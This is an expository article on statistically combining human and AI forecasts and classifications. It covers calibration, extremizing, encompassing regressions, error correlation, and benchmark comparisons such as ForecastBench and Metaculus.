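Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that this problem is general. If two or more calibrated forecasters give different forecasts, any weighted average that uses more than one of them is uncalibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that it stays too close to the event's overall frequency, or base rate.

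Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extended the proof to forecasts of quantities and explained it through variance. A calibrated forecaster with no information always gives the long-run average, and the more a calibrated forecaster knows, the more their forecasts vary. A combination that used everyone's information would therefore vary at least as much as the best-informed forecaster's forecasts, but averages vary less. In the a + b + u example, the model's forecasts have a variance of 4 and the sum has a variance of 5, while the best average has a variance of 2.6.

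They also simulated five forecasters who each knew between 12% and 20% of what determined an outcome with a variance of 1. When no two forecasters knew the same thing, the best weighted average of their forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.70, while the sum of the forecasts had an error of 0.20. When all five shared most of their knowledge, the best weighted average had an error of 0.79 and the best possible rule had an error of 0.68. That rule added four of the forecasts and subtracted three times the fifth, which came from the forecaster who knew only the shared part, so that the shared part counted once instead of four times.

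### When to push an average further

The usual remedy is to extremize the average, which means moving it further out:

new forecast = base rate + d × (average − base rate)

With d at 1, this is the ordinary average. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, note that setting d to the number of forecasters recovers the exact answer when each forecaster knows a separate part of a sum. In the a + b + u example, doubling the plain average lowers the error from 6.25, the worst of the combinations so far, to 5, the best possible. The right d depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. In Satopää and Ungar's simulation, it was about 5 when the five forecasters shared no information and 1.3 when they shared a lot.

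Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, distinguish two reasons why average forecasts are too close to 50%. The first is that the probability scale has limits. If the best possible forecast is 95%, a judge can be at most 5 points too high but can be far too low, so random errors pull the average toward 50%. Taking the median avoids this. The second is that each judge sensibly makes a less extreme forecast to allow for information they lack, even though another judge may have it. This also affects the median, and it is the reason that matters when combining different evidence.

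The adjustment should move the average forecast away from the base rate, so describing it as "toward 0 or 1" can mislead. In Satopää and Ungar's example, it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have found evidence for rain, so the combined forecast should be above 30%, even though 0 is the nearest extreme.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a much stronger case. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their flags are independent among the sick and among the healthy. In a million patients, 1,000 have the disease. The doctor and the AI system each flag 700 of them and 9,990 healthy people, so if we know only that one of them flagged a patient, that patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. Both flag 490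 of the sick but only about 100 of the healthy, so a patient with two flags has an 83.1% chance of being ill.

The correct way to combine the two flags is to multiply odds, whereas averaging their 6.5% probabilities just gives 6.5% again. The odds of disease start at 1 to 999, and each flag multiplies them by 70, since a sick person is 70 times as likely as a healthy one to be flagged. If doctors treat only patients who are more likely than not to be ill, neither flag alone would lead to treatment, and both sources would look worthless if tested separately.

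The result depends heavily on independence. If the doctor flags 5% instead of 1% of the healthy people whom the AI system has flagged, the chance of disease after two flags falls to about 50%. If the doctor flags half of them, perhaps because the same shadow on an X-ray misleads both, the chance falls to 9%.

No single value of d would work for these patients. When one source flags a patient and the other doesn't, the average of the two probabilities is 3.3%, but the true chance is 2.1%, so the average needs to move toward the base rate. The guarantees for extremizing depend on a condition that Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes as diminishing returns, meaning roughly that each further piece of evidence is worth less once the others are known. This example breaks that condition, because the second flag reduces the expected squared error about eight times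 as much as the first.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*, reach a conclusion more favorable to extremizing, but under narrower assumptions. In their model, the base rate is 50%, and the forecasters are calibrated and see different parts of one pool of evidence. Extremizing is then more likely to help than to harm unless the forecasts are all the same. But Satopää and his colleagues acknowledge that experts are often poorly calibrated. If a person and a model each say 90% about events that happen 75% of the time, pushing their average to 95% can easily make it worse. An organization should check the calibration of both, and find out what evidence each used, before choosing a d above 1.

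### Testing what the second forecast adds

A record of past cases can show directly whether a person's forecasts contain incremental information. The standard test for quantities is the encompassing regression. One forecast encompasses another if the other adds nothing once the first is known. The analyst fits this equation to the record, choosing the constant and the two coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible:

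outcome = constant + β₁ × model's forecast + β₂ × person's forecast + error

If β₂ is further from zero than chance would explain, the model doesn't encompass the person. In the a + b + u example, both coefficients are 1, so the equation adds the two forecasts instead of averaging them.

The regression coefficients also adjust for overlap. Suppose the outcome is s + a + b + u, with variances of 2, 2, 1 and 5, and both forecasters know s. The model forecasts s + a and the person forecasts s + b. The person already has half of the model's information, a share that Amin and colleagues call information overlap. Adding the forecasts counts s twice and gives an error variance of 7, worse than the model's 6. The best weighted average gives 5.67. The regression gives the model a coefficient of 0.75 and the person 0.5, for an error variance of 5.5. Someone who knew s, a and b separately could reach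 5, but the forecasts reveal only the sums s + a and s + b.

Some analysts force the two coefficients to sum to one, which turns the regression back into a weighted average. This constraint understates what a person with separate evidence adds, and it can also give weight to a person who knows nothing. If a model's forecasts depart from the long-run average by twice as much as they should, someone who always forecasts the long-run average will get half the weight. When the coefficients are free, the regression's constant absorbs any forecast that never changes, so this person gets no credit.

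Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, use a similar test. They remove from the AI's forecast everything that the human's forecast could have predicted and check whether the remainder is related to the outcome. If the decision maker knows that relation, any nonzero relation is enough for the AI to help. Without that knowledge, a guaranteed improvement requires stronger conditions. For example, it is sufficient that the AI's forecast has at least some known minimum relation to the outcome and that the two forecasters' errors are not positively correlated.

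In that theorem, however, "error" means the variation left in a forecast among cases with the same outcome. In the a + b + u example, the correlation between errors of this kind is −0.27, because a high a tends to go with a low b among cases with the same total. The example therefore meets the theorem's condition even though the ordinary errors have a correlation of 0.68.

The regression fits straight lines, so it can miss the value of a planner whose judgment helps only in a few unusual weeks. It also tests only the forecasts, not the evidence behind them. Suppose an event happens if two fair coins match, and each of two people sees one coin. Both will always forecast 50%, so no regression on those forecasts can show that either person has useful information, yet they could predict the event perfectly by telling each other what they saw. The record may also go out of date. Hendry and Clements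 show that after a sudden shift in the economy, a forecast that previously added nothing can become the better one, so a single test is weak grounds for dropping a forecaster permanently.

### The gain in likelihood

For yes/no events, analysts can compare two fitted equations. One predicts the event from the model's probability alone, and the other also uses the person's. The likelihood of each equation is the probability it gives to the whole series of observed outcomes. The person's forecasts contain incremental information if adding them raises the likelihood by more than chance would. Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood so that they can sum the gains from individual cases.

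Amin and colleagues connect this to information theory. When forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the value of a signal equals its mutual information with the outcome, which is the amount of uncertainty it removes. In the coin basket, the uncertainty starts at one bit, as for a fair coin toss. One flip removes 0.31 bits on average, and a second flip removes another 0.24. If the second forecaster saw the same flip as the first, the second forecast adds nothing. Given a record of many such draws, this measure therefore distinguishes the two situations that looked identical from the forecasts.

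Adding a forecast, even a useless one, can't lower the likelihood on the data used to fit the equations. A fair comparison therefore needs a significance test or, better, new cases. The result also depends on the choice of equation. The usual one adds the logarithms of the two forecasts' odds, which suits the independent disease flags but would show no gain from the matching coins. The logarithmic penalty for false certainty also has no limit, so one forecast of 0% for an event that happens can outweigh a long good record. Finally, a gain in likelihood need not change any decision. Moving a patient's probability from 2% to 4% is informative, but it makes no difference if treatment starts at 50%.

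### Agreement in errors beyond chance

Many records show only whether each answer was right or wrong. Two accurate judges will agree on most cases by chance, simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters. If the two judges are right in shares p₁ and p₂ of cases, then:

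chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that the two judges are both right or both wrong. Kappa is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases. Suppose a model reads 90 of 100 scans correctly and a doctor reads 80 correctly. Chance agreement is 0.74. If they are both wrong on 5 scans, the observed agreement is 0.80 and kappa is 0.23. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 2 scans.

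Kappa is hard to interpret when one judge is much more accurate than the other. If the doctor is wrong on all 10 scans that the model gets wrong, the doctor can't correct any of the model's errors, yet kappa is only 0.62, the highest value these accuracies allow. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa is zero whenever one judge is perfect. A reader could take that zero to mean that the judges' errors are independent and expect the other judge to help, but a perfect judge has no errors to correct.

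Klein and colleagues show that when the two judges are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of answers that one judge would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. This describes the pattern and doesn't show that anyone copied. Estimating kappa precisely also takes a lot of data. In their simulations, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.5 is about 0.2 wide even with 400 cases.

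Kappa has a version of the shared-noise problem, because some cases are hard for everyone. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that a model's kappa with a group of people is a rescaled covariance between the model's correctness and the share of people who get each item right. If half the images in a set are blurred, two judges who are each right on 95% of clear images and 55% of blurred ones, with independent errors within each type, have a kappa of 0.21, even though only the blur links their errors.

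Kappa also ignores which wrong answer each judge gave. If a person and a model both call a wolf a dog, their agreement hides the mistake, but if one says dog and the other says fox, their disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses a second measure, also corrected for chance, of how often two judges chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Neither measure uses confidence, so a doctor who was 51% sure of a wrong diagnosis counts the same as one who was 99% sure.

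## Scored forecasts: what people, markets and AI add to one another

Forecasting tournaments keep the paired records that these tests need. Organizers put the same questions to many forecasters, collect their probabilities before anyone knows the answers, and score them afterwards. ForecastBench, a public benchmark that poses new questions in each round, does this for AI systems. Half of its questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Manifold, which already have a market price or crowd forecast, and the other half concern data series such as share prices. For comparison, about 40 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, answered one round in July 2024.

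### How accurate AI forecasters are now

The best AI systems are about as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The top system, Cassi AI's, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. Chance could easily explain the difference in accuracy between it and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On the market questions, which more often call for judgment about one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

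The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, cautions that its human forecasts date from 2024. It therefore has to adjust for differences in question difficulty, and this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It also cautions that many of the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. The institute has announced a new round of superforecaster forecasts for fall 2026, which would allow a direct comparison.

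Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a financial interest in the answer, objected more sharply later that month in *Not So Fast*. It argued that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. It also doubted that the leading AI systems were forecasting independently, because the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts.

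More recent human forecasts come from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots. It picks the bots by their scores on a separate set of questions and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points. In spring 2026, they led by an average of 1.25 points per question on 99 shared questions, with a 95% interval from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points that summer, with a p-value of 0.935.

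The individual rankings are less even. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer. A Claude model with news search came 33rd in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a public contest with 1,130 human entrants, but *AI forecasting in 2026* also ranks it 33rd against just the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of the questions. Some skeptics have still changed their minds. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks they are close.

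When two forecasters are equally accurate, a plain average of their forecasts lowers the error variance by a fraction of (1 − r)/2, where r is their error correlation. The reduction is a quarter at a correlation of 0.5 and a twentieth at 0.9. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that r can't be estimated from ForecastBench for Cassi's system and the superforecasters because they answered entirely different questions. It could be estimated for the professionals and bots on Metaculus, who answered the same questions. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the two teams were not simply missing on the same questions by the same amounts.

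Averaging also improved the bots' forecasts, but only up to a point. In the spring, the top bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2, and larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points. Those teams counted every bot equally, so the many weak ones outweighed the few good ones. The best open-source entry in the spring used a different approach, and its maker included the model Grok partly because Grok's forecasts correlated weakly with those of the other models.

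### Using an AI whose quality is uncertain

A person who starts using an AI system can quickly learn how its forecasts compare with their own, but needs longer to learn how well the AI's forecasts predict outcomes. A scientist, for example, can ask a language model to predict the results of many experiments but can run only a few. Byun and Wilder worked out when someone in this position can be sure of doing better with the AI than alone.

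The researchers' guarantee for errors that are not positively correlated extends to positively correlated ones only when:

shared error < AI's minimum relation to the outcome × share of the variation the person leaves unexplained

The shared error is the largest possible covariance between the two forecasts among cases with the same outcome. The AI's minimum relation is the smallest possible covariance between its forecasts and the outcome. The formula also assumes that the person's forecasts are already calibrated.

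Suppose the outcomes have a variance of 5 and the person's forecasts account for 60% of it, leaving an error variance of 2. If the AI's covariance with the outcome is at least 2, the shared error must be below 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, for the guarantee to hold. If the person instead accounted for 90% of the variance, the limit would fall to 0.2, so the guarantee is harder to obtain for better forecasters.

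The guaranteed improvement is the square of the gap between the two sides of the formula, divided by the variance of the AI's forecasts. If that variance is 4 and there is no shared error, the first person's error variance falls by at least 0.16, or 8%. With a shared error of 0.3, the guaranteed improvement is 3%.

These limits come from not knowing how good the AI is. A record of outcomes is therefore valuable even if it shows that the AI is mediocre, because the AI can then safely be given a small weight.

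### Measured error correlations

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and AI errors in two sets of real forecasts. On 181 ForecastBench questions, the correlation between the errors of GPT-5 and human forecasters was 0.963. In the second set, where people and the smaller GPT-5-mini predicted the size of the effects in 43 social-science survey experiments, it was 0.216.

The ForecastBench figure needs a lot of caution because the human forecasts in that comparison had an average squared error of 0.514. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and choosing 0% or 100% by coin toss would have scored about 0.5. By Dominus's calculation, the superforecasters scored 0.083 on the benchmark's market questions, so the 0.514 can hardly describe how well people forecast. Byun and Wilder describe their data in an appendix but don't explain the figure there.

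Reversed outcomes, with "yes" recorded as "no" and "no" as "yes", could produce such a result. One prompt told GPT-5 to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. That should have made it less accurate, but its squared error fell from 0.451 to 0.216. Reversed outcomes would also raise the error correlation. If a person and a model both give an event a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, but the data record that it did, both appear to have an error of +0.9. This explanation is only an inference from the published scores, but until someone finds the cause, the error correlation of 0.963 is poor evidence about how far people and GPT-5 make the same mistakes.

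Even if the outcomes were correct, a correlation this high would not show that the two forecasters have the same information. The two people guessing at a coin toss in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.96, although neither had any information about the toss.

The social-science figures are more plausible. The human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.0104. Calibrating them, by fitting a line from past forecasts to past results, cut the error to 0.00524. Adding the AI's forecasts then reduced it only to 0.00510. Most of the improvement therefore came from calibration, and an analyst who skipped that step could easily have credited the improvement to the AI.

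The researchers also tried to make the AI's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. The table gives the results for the survey experiments, where calibrated human forecasts alone had a squared error of 0.00524.

| Instruction to the AI | AI's squared error | Error correlation with people | Squared error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forecast | 0.0285 | 0.216 | 0.00510 |
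| Predict the human error and correct for it | 0.0230 | 0.175 | 0.00520 |
| Reason differently from a first attempt | 0.0185 | 0.213 | 0.00519 |
| Go against typical forecasters | 0.0351 | −0.338 | 0.00490 |

The contrarian instruction produced the least accurate AI forecasts but the best combined forecast, which improved on the calibrated human forecasts by 6.5%. The instruction that produced the most accurate AI forecasts led to an improvement of only 1%. These differences are small, and the contrarian instruction's advantage could disappear on new experiments. Of the 12 pairings of an instruction with a set of forecasts, only one, which used the contrarian instruction, made the error correlation negative, so prompting is not a reliable way to produce a negative correlation.

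Another test shows how poorly weights can transfer between topics. Byun and Wilder fitted a combination to the survey experiments on all topics but one, applied it to the remaining topic, and compared it with a combination fitted to that topic itself. The weights from other topics did worse on seven of the ten topics. Their squared error was about six times as large for experiments on immigration attitudes and on race, and about the same for experiments on framing, which concerns how the wording of an issue affects opinion. With only 43 experiments, each topic had few cases, but a laboratory would still be unwise to assume that weights learned from one line of research suit another.

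### An AI system and a liquid market

A market price is a useful stand-in for human judgment because it combines the views of many people with money or reputation at stake. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Alur, Stadie and colleagues at a laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater compared an AI system with market prices on 1,610 questions. The questions came from liquid prediction markets, which have enough trading for prices to reflect news quickly.

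In one system, several AI agents independently search the news and each give a probability. A supervising agent looks for where they disagree and runs more searches to settle those points. Finally, the system moves the forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. Single runs were unstable, and a plain average of many runs was hard to beat. A model that read all the forecasts and wrote a final one gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the average. The supervising agent helped because it looked for missing facts.

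The market was still more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.111 against 0.126 for the AI. But a combination that gave the AI 33% of the weight scored 0.106, better than either. These figures are enough to estimate the error correlation. Putting them into the formula for the variance of a combination gives:

0.106 = 0.67² × 0.111 + 0.33² × 0.126 + 2 × 0.33 × 0.67 × c

The average product of the two errors, c, is therefore about 0.096. Dividing it by the square root of 0.111 × 0.126 (0.118) gives an error correlation of 0.81. Working backward from the formula for the best weight gives 0.82, so the published figures are consistent. The AI would get a positive weight at any correlation below 0.94, the square root of 0.111/0.126.

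The two forecasters therefore had highly correlated errors, and the less accurate one still improved the combination. Their similar accuracy helped. The same calculation gives a plain average of the two forecasts a score of about 0.107, so even a trader who did not know the best weight would have beaten the market price by averaging. The 4.5% improvement is small, but overfitting is unlikely to explain it, because estimating one weight from 1,610 questions adds very little error.

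A bigger concern is that, in tests on past questions, the AI's searches may return something written after the forecast date. Such a leak would give the AI information that the market price lacked and make it look more useful in combination with the market than it is. Alur and colleagues built a procedure to detect leaks and ran a smaller test on markets that were still open. The AI was highly competitive with the market in that test, which makes leaks a less likely explanation for its accuracy.

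In their results on ForecastBench's market questions, however, the AI was more accurate than the market price, and adding the price to its forecasts did not improve them. A crowd's forecast can therefore deserve two thirds of the weight in one setting and add nothing in another. The AI had searched the news, and if it had already found what the traders knew, the less accurate price would have had nothing to contribute.

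### What models and superforecasters add to a price

The most extensive test of what AI forecasts add to a market price is Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). The paper names no individual authors, and the group develops forecasting systems. It used about 371,000 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds between 2024 and 2026, made by models from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 families. For each model, the researchers measured how much the likelihood increased when they added its forecasts to the price.

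The reported gain is in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms, so one bit is 0.69 nats. A gain of 0.001 nats per forecast would typically raise the probability assigned to the actual outcome from, for example, 70% to 70.1%. A gain of 0.09 nats would raise it from 70% to about 77%. A market price of 95% leaves little room for improvement, because even someone who knew the outcome could add only 0.2 nats on average.

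The models added 0.0012 nats, and the newer ones added no more than the older ones. On the 2024 round that people also answered, 23 superforecasters added an average of 0.091 nats each, about 75 times as much. Both figures are corrected for small samples, because fitting a second forecast raises the likelihood by about 1/(2N) on average even if the forecast is useless, where N is the number of questions. With 250 questions the correction is 0.002 nats, which is more than the models' gain after correction. The superforecasters had answered about 28 questions each, so their correction was 0.018 nats, and most of their gain remained after it.

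The gap isn't due to the groups answering different questions either. On the 56 questions that the superforecasters answered, adding the models' forecasts made the market price less accurate by 0.003 nats, while adding the superforecasters' forecasts improved it by 0.084 nats. The superforecasters probably added more, but the size of their advantage is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.177 nats.

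These people had also seen the market price. Dominus found that all 90 market questions in the human round came with a price, and quoted one superforecaster who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The 0.091 nats therefore measures what people add when they start from a price and adjust it. The regression can separate their adjustments from the price, so it can still detect what they know even if they partly copied the price. But we can't tell from the record how closely their errors would have matched the market's if they hadn't seen the price.

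Timing may account for part of the superforecasters' contribution. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and a diligent person can follow the news in the meantime. Vaticinus Research found a Brier score of 0.131 for the price on the superforecasters' questions and 0.087 for their median forecast. Dominus, who used the price on the due date, found 0.100 for the price and 0.083 for the superforecasters on almost the same questions. If Vaticinus Research used the older price, as the difference between the two comparisons suggests, more than half of the superforecasters' lead in its analysis came from having later news.

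Vaticinus Research adds that prices tend to be slightly biased and that some of the superforecasters' gain may come from correcting this bias. A formula could make the same correction without human judgment.

Models forecast much better when they see a market price, but mainly because they move toward it. Vaticinus Research compared runs of the same model with and without the price in its prompt. The price improved the Brier score in all 17 model families, but the models still added almost no information beyond it. Dominus reports the same pattern. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own models averaged 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price they were given.

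Dominus is a pseudonym, but the post explains its method and links to its code. It compared 527 entries with the market price, and 442 were clearly less accurate. With that many tests, some entries will seem to beat the market by luck, and after a correction for this, none was clearly more accurate. Two possible exceptions, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, had p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Other people had singled out both before the analysis, so there is a case for judging them without the correction.

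Combining the 442 entries with the price could in principle still improve the forecast, as it did with Bridgewater's system. The likelihood test checks for this improvement, which is close to zero for ordinary language models.

The Bridgewater result looks much better than the average for the models in the Vaticinus analysis. If the combination's probabilities were calibrated, its improvement of 0.005 in the Brier score would correspond to at least 0.01 nats, about eight times that average. The difference may come from the AI doing its own research. Bridgewater's agents kept searching until they had enough information, while the Vaticinus average covers models that ForecastBench runs with standard prompts, some with news articles and many without. Systems that outside teams submitted to ForecastBench, many of which also use tools, added 0.004 nats, but that figure falls to almost zero without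 their best round. It is plausible that AI needs to do its own research to add information to a market price, but nobody has tested this properly.

The same idea fits a smaller *Financial Times* comparison, described by Good Judgment, of an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI matched the market, and its explanations listed market trackers as a main source. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, but the company is describing its own forecasters, and there are only eight scheduled decisions a year.

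### Whether better models add less

As models improve, their forecasts may become more like people's. *Crowdsourced versus Large Language Models Forecasting* (Jeddi, Segovia-Martín and Servan-Schreiber, 2026) calls this the accuracy–correlation effect. According to Vaticinus Research's summary, forecasts from more accurate models correlate more with the human consensus and so add less when combined with it.

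In the store example, a forecaster with an error variance of 100 had a partner with a variance of 225 and an error correlation of 0.2, and their best combination had an error variance of 81.5. Suppose the partner's variance falls to 121, but the correlation rises to 0.8. The best combination would then have a variance of 96.8. Although the partner's error variance has fallen by almost half, adding its forecast would reduce the first forecaster's error variance by only 3.2, compared with 18.5 before.

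Some of this rise in correlation is unavoidable, because as both forecasters improve, the unpredictable part they share makes up more of their remaining errors. Correlation can also rise because models learn from the same news and published forecasts as people, or because people consult models. Spiro examined this last possibility in Metaculus forecasts after the release of ChatGPT.

The ForecastBench record is consistent with the idea that a less accurate model can improve a combined forecast, but doesn't establish it. Across the 130 model configurations in the 2024 round, accuracy and added information were almost unrelated. Over all 25 rounds, Llama 3.1 405B added the most information to the market price, at 0.013 nats, while o3, one of the two most accurate models, added none. But the measure is too noisy to rank individual models. When Vaticinus Research split the questions into two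 halves, a model's rank in one half barely predicted its rank in the other.

### Stock analysts and an AI

In an earlier study, human experts were mostly less accurate than an AI but still had something to add, as AI does in the market comparisons. Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, trained an AI on company disclosures, industry trends and economic data to predict stock returns. The AI beat most professional analysts, but combining the analysts' forecasts with the AI's information still improved the predictions and greatly reduced the number of extreme errors.

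The analysts did best where knowledge of a company or industry mattered most, such as for firms in financial distress or firms whose value lies mainly in intangible assets like patents and brands. The AI did best where there was more relevant public information than a person could read. An investment firm that gave its analysts' forecasts the same weight for every company would therefore waste some of what they know. Estimating a separate weight for each of these two kinds of company would work better, provided the firm had enough past forecasts of each.

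## Scored classifications: diagnosis, images, reoffending and content checks

Stock returns and probabilities are numbers, so an analyst can average two forecasts and give the less accurate one a tenth of the weight. Many other judgments are categories, such as whether a scan shows a tumor or whether a post breaks the rules. A vote on a category either changes the answer or has no effect, which makes it harder for a less accurate judge to help.

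### Votes from unequal judges

Suppose a model classifies 90% of cases correctly and a person 80%. When they disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, and it is more often the model. If their errors are independent, the model alone is right in 18% of cases and the person alone in 8%. The difference equals the 10-point gap in their accuracy at any error correlation, because cases that both get right or both get wrong don't contribute to the gap. A rule that uses only the two votes can therefore do no better than follow the model every time. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) likewise state in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* that a weighted majority vote between two judges never beats the better one.

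This assumes that the rule treats a yes and a no alike. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are ill. The model finds 14 of them and wrongly flags 4 healthy people, so it is right about 90 patients. A cautious doctor flags only 8 patients, all of them ill, and is right about 88. If the model missed 3 of those 8, a hospital that treats everyone flagged by either one is right about 93. The doctor is less accurate overall, but a yes from the doctor is more reliable than a no from the model. The hospital can know this only if it records the doctor's and the model's errors on ill and healthy patients separately.

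A third judge can also make a weaker judge useful. If all the judges err independently, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of that judge's odds of being right. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the odds, as with the two disease flags. The model's odds are 9 to 1. The two people are each right 80% of the time, so their odds are 4 to 1 each. If they agree on a different answer from the model's, their combined odds of 16 to 1 are enough to overrule it.

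The weighted vote then gives the same answer as a simple majority. All three judges are right in 57.6% of cases, the model and exactly one person in 28.8%, and only the two people in 6.4%, so the vote is right in 92.8% of cases. The two people overrule the model correctly in 6.4% of cases and wrongly in 3.6%.

The two people must each be more than 75% accurate to outvote a model that is 90% accurate. If they are only 70% accurate, a correctly weighted vote always matches the model's answer, and a simple majority vote would be right 86.8% of the time. To outvote a model that is 99% accurate, each person would have to be about 91% accurate.

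The improvement also shrinks if the two people tend to make the same mistakes, because they then agree on wrong answers more often. An error correlation of 0.22 between them eliminates the 2.8-point improvement, even if both still err independently of the model.

### What confidence adds

With only two judges, stated confidence can settle disagreements in place of a third vote. Suppose the model is calibrated, and is 98% sure on 80 of every 100 cases and 58% sure on the other 20. It is still right on 90 in total. If the person is right on 80% of both groups, letting them decide the 20 uncertain cases raises the number of correct answers to 94.4.

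That improvement disappears if the person is also right on only 58% of the uncertain cases. This could easily happen, since a blurred scan is hard for both the person and the model. The model's confidence helps only if low confidence marks cases where the model is likely to be wrong and the person does better.

### People and image classifiers

The founding study of this approach is Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. The researchers distorted 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens, at four levels of noise each. They asked 145 people to classify 200 images each and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs, each retrained to four different degrees on distorted images, gave a probability for every category. The people and programs classified the images without access to each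 other's answers.

To combine the answers, the researchers built a statistical model of how they arise:

1. For each image, both judges have a hidden score for each of the 16 labels. The correct label tends to score higher than the wrong ones, and the gap is larger for a better judge.
2. The two judges' scores for a label vary together to some extent. The latent correlation measures how much.
3. The person usually chooses the label with the highest score, and reports more confidence when that score is higher. The program's scores are visible in its probabilities.
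4. The researchers fit the model to images with known labels. For new images, they work backward from the two judges' answers to the most probable label.

The latent correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. These are correlations between hidden scores once the true label is known, so they aren't directly comparable with the error correlations in earlier sections.

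Steyvers and colleagues also set a stricter standard for complementarity than beating the better judge alone. A person paired with a program had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs. Such mixed pairs often did, but only when the person and the program were about equally accurate. Pairing a person with AlexNet, the weakest program, sometimes helped less than pairing them with a second person.

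The researchers derived a formula for how far the two accuracies can differ. Part of it resembles the correlation limit for numerical forecasts. The weaker judge's choice of a label counts as evidence for that label only if the latent correlation is below the ratio of the weaker judge's ability to separate right labels from wrong ones to the stronger judge's.

The table applies the formula to a program that classifies 90% of images correctly. It shows how accurate a person would need to be to add more to that program than a second, equally accurate program would, assuming a latent correlation of 0.71 between the two programs.

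| Latent correlation between person and program | Accuracy the person needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.33 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 86% |

The middle row uses roughly the correlation the researchers measured. With 16 categories, guessing would be right about 6% of the time, so a person with independent judgments could be wrong on most images and still be the better partner. At a correlation of 0.6, the person has to be nearly as accurate as the program.

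Confidence made a large difference on the most distorted images. The method was right 63.6% of the time when it used only the two labels, and 74.8% when it also used both judges' confidence and a record of which categories each tended to confuse. Accuracy fell to 73.8% without the person's confidence and to 70.1% without the program's. The program's confidence probably helped more because the programs rated all 16 labels, while each person rated only the one they chose.

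Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used the same images to study how well a judge's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means confidence is useless. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the AI. Their formula predicts that the pair will be right 85.4% of the time if the AI is 85% accurate but scores 60% on this measure, and 88.7% of the time if the AI is 75% accurate but scores 90%. On the image data, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the pairs' actual accuracy, and some less accurate judges were better partners.

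The image programs date from the 2010s, so their accuracy is only of historical interest. The formulas still apply to newer models, but the correlations between errors need measuring again.

### When both judges see the same evidence

Kerrigan and colleagues simplified the method so that people only need to give a label. They recorded how often people gave each label to each kind of image, and used these rates to update the program's probabilities. As few as ten labeled examples were enough to estimate the rates. On the distorted images, the program was wrong 11.1% of the time, people 10.0% and the combination 6.6%. On a set of small, undistorted images, the error rates were 6.1%, 4.6% and 2.9%.

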